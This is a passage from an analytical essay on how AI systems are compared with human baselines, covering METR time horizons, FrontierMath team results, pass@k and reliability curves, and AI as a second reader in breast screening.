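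METR keeps only the successes because it would need many more attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task depends on the time spent. Many of the human failures also had causes, such as boredom or a better-paid task elsewhere, that don't apply to an AI. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts heavily skew the human times, and because the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the ordinary average.

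Measuring a task's length from successful attempts alone can underestimate it, because slow people are more likely to give up. Suppose five people would need 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours for a task, and anyone who hasn't finished after eight hours gives up. Four finish, and the geometric mean of their times is 2.8 hours, which is 29% less than the 4 hours for all five. On a task four times as long, only two finish, and the geometric mean of their times is 5.7 hours, which is 65% less than the 16 hours for all five.

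Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be worst on long tasks. If those tasks are harder than their recorded lengths suggest, METR is underestimating both the AI systems and how fast they are improving. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, a smaller correction than my invented example might suggest.

Correcting for failures depends on knowing why people stopped. If the third person had left after ten minutes for a better-paid task, the same formula would give "at least 38 minutes", which is useless when the fastest success took 60 minutes. METR's pay scheme therefore makes it harder to correct for the failures it encourages. An evaluator should at least record when each person stopped and whether they ran out of time, ideas or patience.

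The choice of average also affects time horizons. In a note on their limits, one of the paper's lead authors at METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer. A ten-hour horizon would then become about 12.5 hours, whereas ErnestScribbler's correction for failures would instead make it about 13 to 15 hours. *Think Fast* uses ordinary averages of correct attempts, so its horizons and METR's wouldn't be quite comparable even if the same people had done the same tasks.

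### Newcomers and maintainers

The largest differences come from how well people already know the work. Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the people who maintained it with outside baseliners. They had times from both for four issues:

| Issue | Maintainer | Outsider | Ratio | Extra time | Score of the outsider's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
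| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

This is where the figure of 5 to 18 times as long comes from. The low end is probably too low, because a score of 0.25 means the fix still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

The extra time outsiders took varies much less than the ratio of their time to the maintainers'. Outsiders seem to have needed an hour or an hour and a half to find their way around the repository, and then worked at something like normal speed. Four issues can't establish this, but if it is roughly right, dividing a sixteen-hour horizon by 5 or 18 would understate the time maintainers need, because an extra hour and a half hardly matters on a two-day job. Large jobs presumably require people to learn more of the code, though,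 so some of the gap would remain.

METR's tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes from public repositories, fit the same pattern. Annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR gave six of the tasks to people who had not spent that time with the code. Four tasks that the annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours.

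Outsiders' completion times were a better guide to what AI could do than maintainers' times. Issue 11, which involved adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and an outsider an hour and a half. The three models METR tested, all now long out of date, never completed it in about 30 runs. Their failure is much less surprising given the outsider's time than the maintainer's.

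However, the models and the outsiders struggled for different reasons. The outsiders often had to look up the tools and techniques, while the models knew those but had trouble with the wider context of the code. Their results might stop matching as models improve at one of these faster than the other.

METR's baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter, while unfamiliarity with the project makes them look longer. METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be even faster than its baseliners. On balance, METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because experts usually know the project they are working on.

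### Errors that change the trend

If all human times are too long by the same factor, all horizons are too high by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. Errors that vary with task length are a bigger problem for a forecast.

Estimates of how long tasks take people can distort measures of AI progress. On SWE-bench Verified, Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons based on annotators' estimates doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. They think a likely cause is that annotators underestimated the time needed for short tasks, which would make weaker models look worse and progress look faster. Claude 3 Opus, an early model that mostly solved short tasks, had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. For the stronger o1, the figures were 51 and 39 minutes.

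METR's long-run trend is less sensitive to errors in task times because it covers a wide range. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds is nearly 15 doublings below a horizon of sixteen hours. If the tasks listed at sixteen hours really take eight, there is one fewer doubling, and the average doubling time is only about 7% longer.

The same mistake matters far more over a short period. A rise from two hours to sixteen in one year is three doublings, or one every four months. If the sixteen-hour tasks take people eight hours, the rise is two doublings, or one every six months. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

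ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, which supports METR's view that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. But the reanalysis couldn't test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks. Kwa and colleagues tried to match people to suitable tasks. If they gave the hardest tasks to the best people, a typical baseliner would take longer on the long tasks than the recorded times suggest, and AI has been improving faster than the chart shows. METR could settle this by releasing data on who attempted which tasks, as ErnestScribbler has requested.

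### The missing measurements on long tasks

METR's original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for six of them. The January 2026 version had 31 such tasks, of which METR had measured human times for only five. For unmeasured tasks in the original suite, METR estimated times from looser test runs and from the times for similar tasks.

The main obstacle is cost. Suppose METR wanted three successes on each of the 26 unmeasured tasks and half of all attempts failed. It would need six attempts per task, each lasting at least eight hours, or at least 1,248 hours in total. That is about half the time spent on all the human attempts in the original paper. At $143.61 an hour, the figure Kwa and colleagues use for an engineer at Google, those hours would cost about $179,000. On the same assumptions, a single task that takes a working month of 167 hours would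 need about 1,000 hours and cost about $144,000.

The much longer tasks that METR added in November also need human times. Kinniment and colleagues explain in an appendix how they estimated difficulty and collected baselines, and Newsroom America refers to estimated human times for the new tasks. If most of these times are still estimates, METR has extended the range of its chart, but Cunningham's doubt about the top of the chart remains.

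The update also includes tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Open-ended work needs qualified graders as well as qualified baseliners. When Kwa and colleagues had people grade the fixes to METR's repository, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91%, while the outside contractors' scores correlated at 50% to 60%. Hiring outsiders as graders may save money but produce scores too noisy to show whether the AI or the person did better.

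## Scoring a team and giving the AI equal attempts

To compare an AI with a team, an evaluator has to turn several people's results into one score. This could be the combined score, which is nine in the ten-task example, or the score from a vote. If two of the three people had needed to agree on the right answer, the group would have scored six, because only six tasks have at least two ticks. The AI scored seven, which is higher than the vote score but lower than the combined score.

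The combined score assumes that the group would recognise a right answer. That is reasonable for a program that can be tested, but much less so for a legal opinion. A vote doesn't need that assumption, but it can miss a right answer that only one person found. For numerical estimates, the usual aggregate is the median. If five forecasters say 60, 80, 95, 130 and 400, the median is 95, and it would still be 95 if the last one had said 4,000. An evaluator can calculate all of these from the answers of people who never met, but has to observe a team at work to measure what its members achieve by dividing up tasks and arguing with each other.

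### The formula for people working apart

Suppose *n* people each have the same chance *p* of solving a task, independently of the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, used this formula to re-examine a well-known experiment. Some twenty years earlier a researcher named Shaw had given three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. The groups did much better, and Shaw gave the credit to the interaction between their members. Lorge and Solomon calculated how often a group of four would contain at least one person who could solve the puzzle unaided:

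| Puzzle | Solved alone | Formula for four people | Solved by groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands crossing a river | 3 of 21 (14%) | 46% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Moving a stack of discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 33% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

For the husbands puzzle, the formula gives a success rate of 1 − (18/21)⁴ ≈ 0.46. The groups did better than the formula on all three puzzles, but with only five groups, chance could easily explain the margin on the first and third. Lorge and Solomon could reject the formula only for the missionaries puzzle. Two of the five groups solved all three puzzles and two solved none, so Lorge and Solomon suspected that the groups differed more in who their members were than in how well those members talked to each other.

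Lorge and Solomon also showed how a group can beat the formula when none of its members can solve the whole puzzle. If a puzzle has two stages, and 15% of people can do both, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, a group of four succeeds 61% of the time when its members pool what they can do. It succeeds 48% of the time if it needs one member who can do both stages. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to match Shaw's 60%, so the match isn't evidence for the model. A real team can therefore do better than a combined score, especially on long jobs with many stages.

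A real team can also fall short of its combined score if the majority talks a member out of the right answer. Lorge and Solomon didn't expect this in Shaw's groups and tested only whether the groups exceeded their combined scores.

### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025 Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, ran a human competition on FrontierMath, its benchmark of 300 very hard mathematics problems. About forty people took part at MIT. Some were exceptional undergraduates, and others had a PhD or were working towards one. Epoch AI split them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Teams could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

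Seven problems were general enough for a bright undergraduate to attempt and were worth one point each. The other sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, worth two points each. Teams earned an extra point for each of the five categories (general and the four advanced fields) in which they answered at least one problem correctly. The winners received $1,000.

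Each team solved three to six of the problems (13% to 26%), and the average was 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its medium reasoning setting, solved five, or 22%. Between them, the teams solved eight different problems, or 35%. The AI did slightly better than the average team, slightly worse than the best one and clearly worse than the teams combined. At least one team also solved each of the five problems that the AI solved.

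Epoch AI thought the human score of 19% was probably too low, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields. It thought the 35% was probably too high, because that figure gives the humans up to eight tries at each problem and the AI one. It guessed that a fair human score for the competition was between 20% and 30%.

Estimating how people would do on the whole benchmark was harder. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the full benchmark, which raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. It therefore put the human baseline at roughly 30–50%. But the same reweighting gave o4-mini about 37%, when it had actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier problems in the competition were probably easier than their counterparts elsewhere in FrontierMath. If that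 inflated the human scores by the same factor as the AI's, the range should be about 15–27%. Nobody knows whether it did, so the human baseline for the full benchmark could be almost anywhere between 15% and 50%.

The time limit probably held people back too. A team of five had 22.5 hours of labour, just under an hour per problem, and participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Teams had little time left to return to problems they could not solve at first.

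AI systems have since scored far above these figures. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, a note by Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three lower tiers, the top of the proposed human range. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, a set of harder problems that wasn't part of the competition.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The correction followed in June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. It isn't clear how many of the competition's 23 problems were among them.

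### Did the teams fail on the same problems?

If eight teams each had a 19% chance of solving each problem and failed independently, together they would be expected to solve 1 − 0.81⁸ ≈ 81% of the problems, or almost 19 of the 23. The actual teams together solved eight, about as many as two independent teams would have (1 − 0.81² ≈ 34%), because they largely failed on the same problems.

As with the overlap between AI models, part of this must come from differences in difficulty. If each team has a 19% chance of solving each of two problems, eight independent teams will have a combined score of 81% on the pair. If one problem is instead easier, at 38%, and the other is impossible, the average is still 19%, but the teams will almost certainly solve the first and never the second, for a combined score of 49%. For a given average, uneven difficulty always lowers the combined score, because extra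 attempts are wasted on problems that another team has already solved or that no team can solve.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check of how much this explains. On the eight problems that needed the least background knowledge, the average team solved about half, and between them the teams solved six. That leaves about 0.4 solved problems per team among the other fifteen, a success rate of 2.5%, and a combined total of two. The formula can then be applied to each group separately:

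| Problems | Average team | Predicted if failures are independent | Actually solved by some team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 needing least background | about 50% | 8.0 | 6 |
| 15 others | about 2.5% | 2.7 | 2 |
| All 23, split this way | 19% | 10.7 (46%) | 8 (35%) |
| All 23, treated as equally hard | 19% | 18.7 (81%) | 8 (35%) |

Sorting the problems into two groups lowers the prediction from 81% to 46%, about three quarters of the way to the real result. The "about 50%" figure is imprecise, so the 46% could easily be off by several points. Using more groups would probably bring the prediction closer still, since two of the eight easier problems seem to have been too hard for everyone.

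Faulty problems would have had the same effect. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a team that solves it correctly gets no credit, and all eight teams appear to have failed because of an error in the benchmark. On fifteen of the 23 problems, no team got credit. If a third of the 23 had fatal errors, as in the benchmark as a whole, those errors would account for about eight of the fifteen, and the teams' combined score on the sound problems would be a little over 50%.

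### Giving the AI as many tries

The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to also run the AI eight times. Epoch AI doesn't report such a test for o4-mini on the competition problems, but it later ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems of the three lower tiers and published the results in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). AI researchers call the combined score of *N* runs "pass@*N*".

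| Runs of GPT-5 | Solved at least once | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 45% | over 99% |
| 32 | 46% | nearly 100% |

Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer problems than the one before, and the last sixteen runs added only four. Like the human teams, the copies mostly succeeded and failed on the same problems.

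Eight runs of GPT-5 together solved 45% more problems than one run did. A similar gain for o4-mini in the competition would raise its score from five problems to about seven, compared with eight for the human teams. In Epoch AI's tests on the full benchmark, twenty runs of o4-mini together solved 33% of the problems, compared with the 19% reported for a single evaluation. A gain of that size would raise o4-mini's competition score to between eight and nine. These projections are crude because the gain from repetition depends on the problems and the settings. But they suggest that most of the gap between o4-mini's 22% and the human teams' 35% came from the number of attempts, and that they would have been about level with equal attempts.

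Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never score above 50%, no matter how many times it ran. To check this, it ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. At the time, Epoch AI allowed for errors in about 10% of the benchmark, but the later review found far more. Some of the ten problems may therefore have had wrong official answers, in which case more runs would not have helped.

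### Time, cost and access to the scorer

Even with eight attempts each, the contest is unequal in other ways. The human teams spent about 180 hours of labour in total. One run of o4-mini, at 5 to 20 minutes per problem, takes between two and eight hours if it does the problems one after another, and several copies could do them all at once. But the teams could search the web, and the models in Epoch AI's ordinary runs can't, which probably means the AI solves fewer problems than it otherwise would. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in Epoch AI's collection of runs that could search the web, solved 14 problems that nothing else had solved.

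Lifland and Jurkovic needed rules for comparing AI with people because part of their forecast depends on when AI will reach a very high score on RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour machine-learning problems. They took their rules from an earlier forecasting survey. One forbids any systematic unfair advantage, such as letting the AI use the internet when people can't. The other, cost parity, means the AI may not use more computing on a task than a person's wages for that task would buy.

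Wages are hard to work out when people and AI solve different tasks, so the survey's rules rank the tasks by what they would cost a person. Suppose ten tasks cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000, and the AI solves six of them. Whichever six it solved, the evaluator adds up the costs of the six cheapest, which come to $2,100. For each of the four unsolved tasks, the evaluator adds $600, the cost of the most expensive of those six, because a person with that budget would also have spent it before giving up. The AI passes if its total cost is no more than $4,500.

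A person's wages for a day can buy many AI runs, so cost parity usually favors the AI far more than equal attempts do. Lifland and Jurkovic let the AI submit many solutions and keep the best one. They justify this by saying that people working on RE-Bench can also check their score whenever they like. Both sides have the same access, but the AI agents called the scorer 25 to 37 times an hour, depending on the set-up, while the human experts called it about three times an hour.

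Giving the AI equal attempts seems fair as a test of who can get the better score, but it is a poor guide to work without a scorer, where somebody has to decide which of the AI's many attempts is any good. Jurkovic guesses that keeping the best of many attempts is worth four to eight months of AI progress on RE-Bench. In the forecast, learning to work without such feedback is a separate step. He expects it to take about three months, Lifland expects about six, and the professional forecasters they consulted said eighteen.

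Checking answers also costs money, which a rule that counts only computing leaves out. Suppose a run on a mathematics problem costs $2 and a mathematician's time to check an answer costs $50 (both figures are invented). Thirty-two runs would cost $64, and checking them up to $1,600 more, so an employer would stop long before the thirty-second run. For a claim about replacing people, the evaluator should equalise the total cost, including checking. For a claim about ability, equal numbers of attempts and equal access to tools and scoring are easier to defend, because otherwise the result changes every time the price of computing falls.

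### A relay of people

Some AI systems now work on one project for days, with many copies and sessions taking over from each other, so a single attempt by one person is not a very good comparison. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in 2026 that the best systems already had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. A critic replied that the estimate reflected the nature of the tasks more than the AI's ability. Many such tasks could also be done by a huge team of people who each knew very little about the project.

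The critic's example was rewriting an existing program with the original and a full set of tests available. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look up how the original behaves, fix that one thing and check that nothing else has broken, and the next newcomer can do the same. The whole job might take one person a year, but nobody has to understand more than a few days' worth of it.

Greenblatt largely accepted this and based a definition on it. An AI has a one-week horizon if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for one week and are then replaced. The team's total labour is capped at about 100 times what the task would normally take, because an unlimited supply of people could complete some tasks by trial and error. He thought this measure was reasonably likely to reduce the month-to-years horizon to a few days.

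An ordinary time horizon measures how long one person would take to do the work in sequence, remembering everything they learn along the way. The relay horizon measures how long any one worker has to stay on the job for it to get done. For the rewritten program, the ordinary measure could be a year and the relay measure a couple of days. For a proof that takes a month of study before anyone can contribute, both measures would be long, because a relay of mathematicians who each work for a week might fail however many of them there were. An AI that succeeds at the first kind of job and fails at the second has a short relay horizon, but its ordinary time horizon could be almost any length, depending on which kind the evaluator included.

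The relay also better matches how people use these systems, since a copy that runs out of working memory leaves notes for its successor. But AI systems may be much better than people at picking up a project from notes. If so, a relay of people is a weak opponent, and an AI could beat it through skill at handovers as much as skill at the work. Greenblatt also points out that a one-week relay horizon would mean considerably more for AI research than an ordinary one-week horizon, but that it is hard to say how much more, because that depends on how much of the work can be divided this way.

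Measuring the relay directly would be very expensive. A task that normally takes a working month of 167 hours could use up to 16,700 hours under the cap, which is more than 400 people working for a week each. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for an engineer, one attempt could cost $2.4 million. For now, the relay is more useful for thinking about long tasks than for scoring them.

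### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening already uses the team standard. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* notes that most European countries have two people read each mammogram, because two readers find more cancers than one. In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), both readers must be human. If they disagree, or in some places if either wants to recall the woman for more tests, the case goes to arbitration, where other readers or a panel make the final decision.

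Much of the research has nevertheless compared AI with one radiologist. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of the ways to fit AI into screening, makes this complaint about an earlier analysis of more than a million examinations. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, made both comparisons. They ran Google's AI on the old mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services, and then looked at who had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Their results come to this for every 1,000 women:

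| | Recalled | Recalled, with cancer | Recalled, without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human reader | 55 | 7.5 | 47 |
| Two readers, after arbitration | 40 | 8.0 | 32 |
| AI alone | 65 | 9.3 | 56 |

The AI looks very good compared with the first reader. For every 1,000 women, it finds almost two more cancers and sends nine more healthy women for tests. The tradeoff is less attractive compared with the team, because the AI finds 1.3 more cancers but sends 24 more healthy women for tests.

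Kelly and colleagues conclude that the AI was better than the team at finding cancer and no worse at clearing healthy women. The second conclusion depends on a margin they fixed in advance, which let the AI's rate of clearing healthy women fall up to five percentage points below the team's. Out of every 1,000 women, the team recalled only 32 who were healthy, and the margin allowed the AI to recall about 49 more, so an AI that caused twice as many false alarms as the team would have passed. Kelly and colleagues warn that a small drop in this rate can mean many more unnecessary tests, and they suggest that a stricter threshold for the AI would reduce false alarms while still finding a competitive number of cancers. Setting the threshold so that the AI and the team recall the same number of healthy women would make the comparison much easier to interpret.

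A companion study tested the AI as a member of the team. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the records of 45,602 women from two of the services and replaced the second reader with the AI. They then had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that called for it. This gives both the combined score, where a recall by either reader counts, and the team's final decision:

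| | Cancers caught, either reader | Cancers caught, after arbitration | Healthy women cleared, either reader | Healthy women cleared, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 55.7% | 48.0% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Human and AI | 65.4% | 49.2% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

(The shares of cancers caught look low because they include cancers that appeared up to three years later, many of which no reader could have seen.)

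On the combined score, replacing a human with the AI raises the share of cancers caught by almost ten percentage points. After arbitration the gain is 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The arbitrating pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who turned out to have cancer, and for 80 of them the cancer was found only later, between screenings or at the next one. Lorge and Solomon set aside this case, in which the group rejects a member's correct answer.

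The readers sometimes had good reason to overrule the AI. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the cancer's position was on record, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the readers were looking at a spot with nothing in it. Without arbitration, the human and the AI together would have recalled nearly 12% of healthy women. A clinic can't use a combined score, because it has to decide whom to recall before anyone knows which reader was right. Judged by the team's final decisions, the human and AI pair did about as well as two humans, and Warren and colleagues estimate that it needed 40% less reading time.

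## Measuring how reliably an AI succeeds

Running an AI eight times and counting its best attempt shows what it can do, but most people who give an AI a job get only one attempt. An average score shows how often it will fail, but not on which jobs.

### Two agents that average 80%

Suppose two AI agents, one variable and one fixed, both have an average success rate of 80%. The variable agent has an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. The fixed agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

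Let *p* be the chance that one attempt at a particular task succeeds. Pass@*k*, the combined score of *k* runs, is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all tasks. The chance of succeeding in all *k* attempts is *p*ᵏ, and researchers write its average over all tasks as pass^*k*. Despite the similar names, the two measures move in opposite directions as *k* grows:

| Attempts | Variable agent, at least once | Variable agent, every time | Fixed agent, by either measure |
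|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 51.2% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 32.8% | 80% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 10.7% | 80% |

The two agents also differ in where their variance comes from. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single result on a randomly chosen task is *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average success rate. For both agents that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If *p* is an agent's success rate on a particular task, this variance is the sum of the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures variation between attempts at the same task, and the variance of *p*, which measures variation between tasks. All of the variable agent's 0.16 comes from variation between attempts, and all of the fixed agent's comes from variation between tasks. An evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell how much comes from each source.

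A handful of runs per task is enough to separate them, but the evaluator has to be careful with the arithmetic. If an agent solves a task in four of five runs, its estimated chance of three straight successes is 40%, because only four of the ten ways to pick three of those runs avoid the failure. Averaged over many tasks, this method gives the right answer, while cubing the success rate (0.8³, or 51%) gives one that is too high.

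These measures are easy to misread. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 52% of a set of routine business tasks in all five runs, the best result among 18 models. Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, compares this to a coin flip, but an agent with a 50% chance on every task would solve only about 3% of them in all five runs. GPT-5.5's score rises only to about 60% under Toloka's most generous scoring. If that scoring gives credit for one success in five runs, the model failed about 40% of the tasks every time and had mixed results on only about 8%, so its result on a given task was usually the same in every run.

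### From the 50% horizon to any other

Time horizons use an average success rate too, but let it vary with the length of the task. The curve that Kwa and colleagues fit to each model's results is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives ½. To find the horizon at any other success rate, rearrange it to get (*t*/*h*)^β = (1 − *p*)/*p*, and therefore

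*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/β)

When *p* is 80%, (1 − *p*)/*p* is ¼, so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon. The two horizons therefore determine β and every other horizon on the curve. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 10.7 times its 80% horizon, which gives β ≈ 0.58. For GPT-5 on the same suite, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. Claude Mythos Preview's horizons, from May 2026, are more recent and were measured on the newer suite.

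| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β | Implied 90% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.81 | 9 min | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.58 | 7 min | 7 seconds |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h | 4 h | 1.0 | 1 h 47 min | 10 min |

The last two columns show only what the formula implies, and the 99% column shows why the formula is unreliable at that level. Claude Opus 4.5 had longer horizons than GPT-5 at both 50% and 80%, yet its implied 99% horizon is only a quarter as long as GPT-5's. The formula uses a single β for the whole curve, so when a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens and implies more failures on short tasks, even if the model hasn't got any worse at them.

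METR's note on the limits of time horizons, by one of the paper's lead authors, acknowledges that better performance on tasks around the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon, and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. The 80% horizon began as something of an afterthought, to check that the trend didn't depend on the choice of 50%. Even the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

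An 80% horizon also doesn't distinguish the variable agent from the fixed one. It is the task length at which the *average* success rate is 80%, so a model could reach it by always solving four-fifths of the tasks of that length and never solving the rest. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third and sometimes solved the rest, which suggests that real models fall between the two agents. If it succeeds half the time on the tasks it sometimes solves, its average is 50%, and three runs would all succeed on 37.5% of the tasks. For a model with a 50% chance on every task, that figure would be 12.5%.

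### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in 2025. Suppose a task is a long chain of steps, a mistake at any step ruins the whole attempt, and every minute of human working time carries the same risk of such a mistake. Success then decays with task length the way a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

*p* = (½)^(*t*/*h*)

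Solving for *t* gives *t* = *h* × ln *p* / ln ½. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon. As a check, an AI that completes each of three stretches of work 80% of the time completes all three 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord's model has no β to adjust, so it predicts that the 50% horizon is always about three times the 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in METR's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, while METR's estimate is 27.

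In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. It adds one number, κ, to Ord's formula:

*p* = (½)^((*t*/*h*)^κ)

If κ is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model he tested, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and a lower value still for people. Larger models had a lower overall risk of failure but not a lower κ. Ord accepted that the risk probably isn't constant.

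A falling risk doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work, though, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, as Ord had pointed out. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 70% risk. The average success rate on one-hour tasks is 60%. If every task carried the same constant risk, the success rate on two-hour tasks would be 0.6² = 36%, but the mixture gives (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 45%. At four hours the rates are 13% and 33%, because nearly all the remaining successes in the mixture are on easy tasks.

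METR's curve fits very slightly better than Hamilton's overall, though each fits better for seven models. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it a more plausible account of how agents fail. Fithian's more flexible curve allows for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. It predicted held-out results better than METR's standard method did, so none of the simple formulas is quite right.

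The choice of curve hardly matters near 50% but matters a lot at high success rates. In the next table, all three curves give Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of sixteen hours, and I set METR's and Hamilton's curves to agree at 80% as well.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk (Ord) | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 26 min | 14 min |
| Logistic (METR) | 4 h | 1 h 47 min | 10 min |
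| Weibull (Hamilton) | 4 h | 1 h 36 min | 5 min |

The gap between Hamilton's curve and METR's was much larger when he fitted both to all the data instead of making them agree at two points. According to Ord, Hamilton's Weibull curve put the 99% horizon at about a twentieth of METR's figure.

### Why nobody can measure 99%

Measuring a 99% horizon directly would avoid having to choose a curve, but it would require far more tasks than anyone has. A METR author asks for about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, while METR's January 2026 suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

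The figure of 300 comes from probability. An AI that fails 1% of the time would succeed 300 times in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. So 300 straight successes rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not rates much lower than that. More generally, *n* straight successes show, at the same confidence level, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability would take about 3,000 straight successes, and 99.999% would take about 300,000. Even 95% takes about 60 in each band, which helps explain why Kwa and colleagues couldn't confidently measure 95% horizons with 170 tasks.

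Running fewer tasks more often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI always fails a certain kind of job, which makes up 1% of the jobs in some field. A suite of 50 randomly chosen tasks has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance of containing none of that kind. The evaluator could then run each task six times, record 300 successes in 300 attempts, and conclude that the AI almost never fails, but it would still fail when customers gave it the missing kind of job. This is why METR's author wants the tasks to be diverse as well as numerous.

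The tasks also have to be nearly free of errors, with far fewer than 1% of them broken, unfair or wrongly marked. If 2% of tasks were faulty, even a perfect AI would score 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Even with 0.5% faulty tasks, a perfect AI would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a recorded failure. With one failure in 300, the evaluator could only say that the failure rate was below about 1.6%. Real benchmarks have far more errors than this. In the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 24 of the 50 tasks contained errors.

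### Twelve measures of reliability

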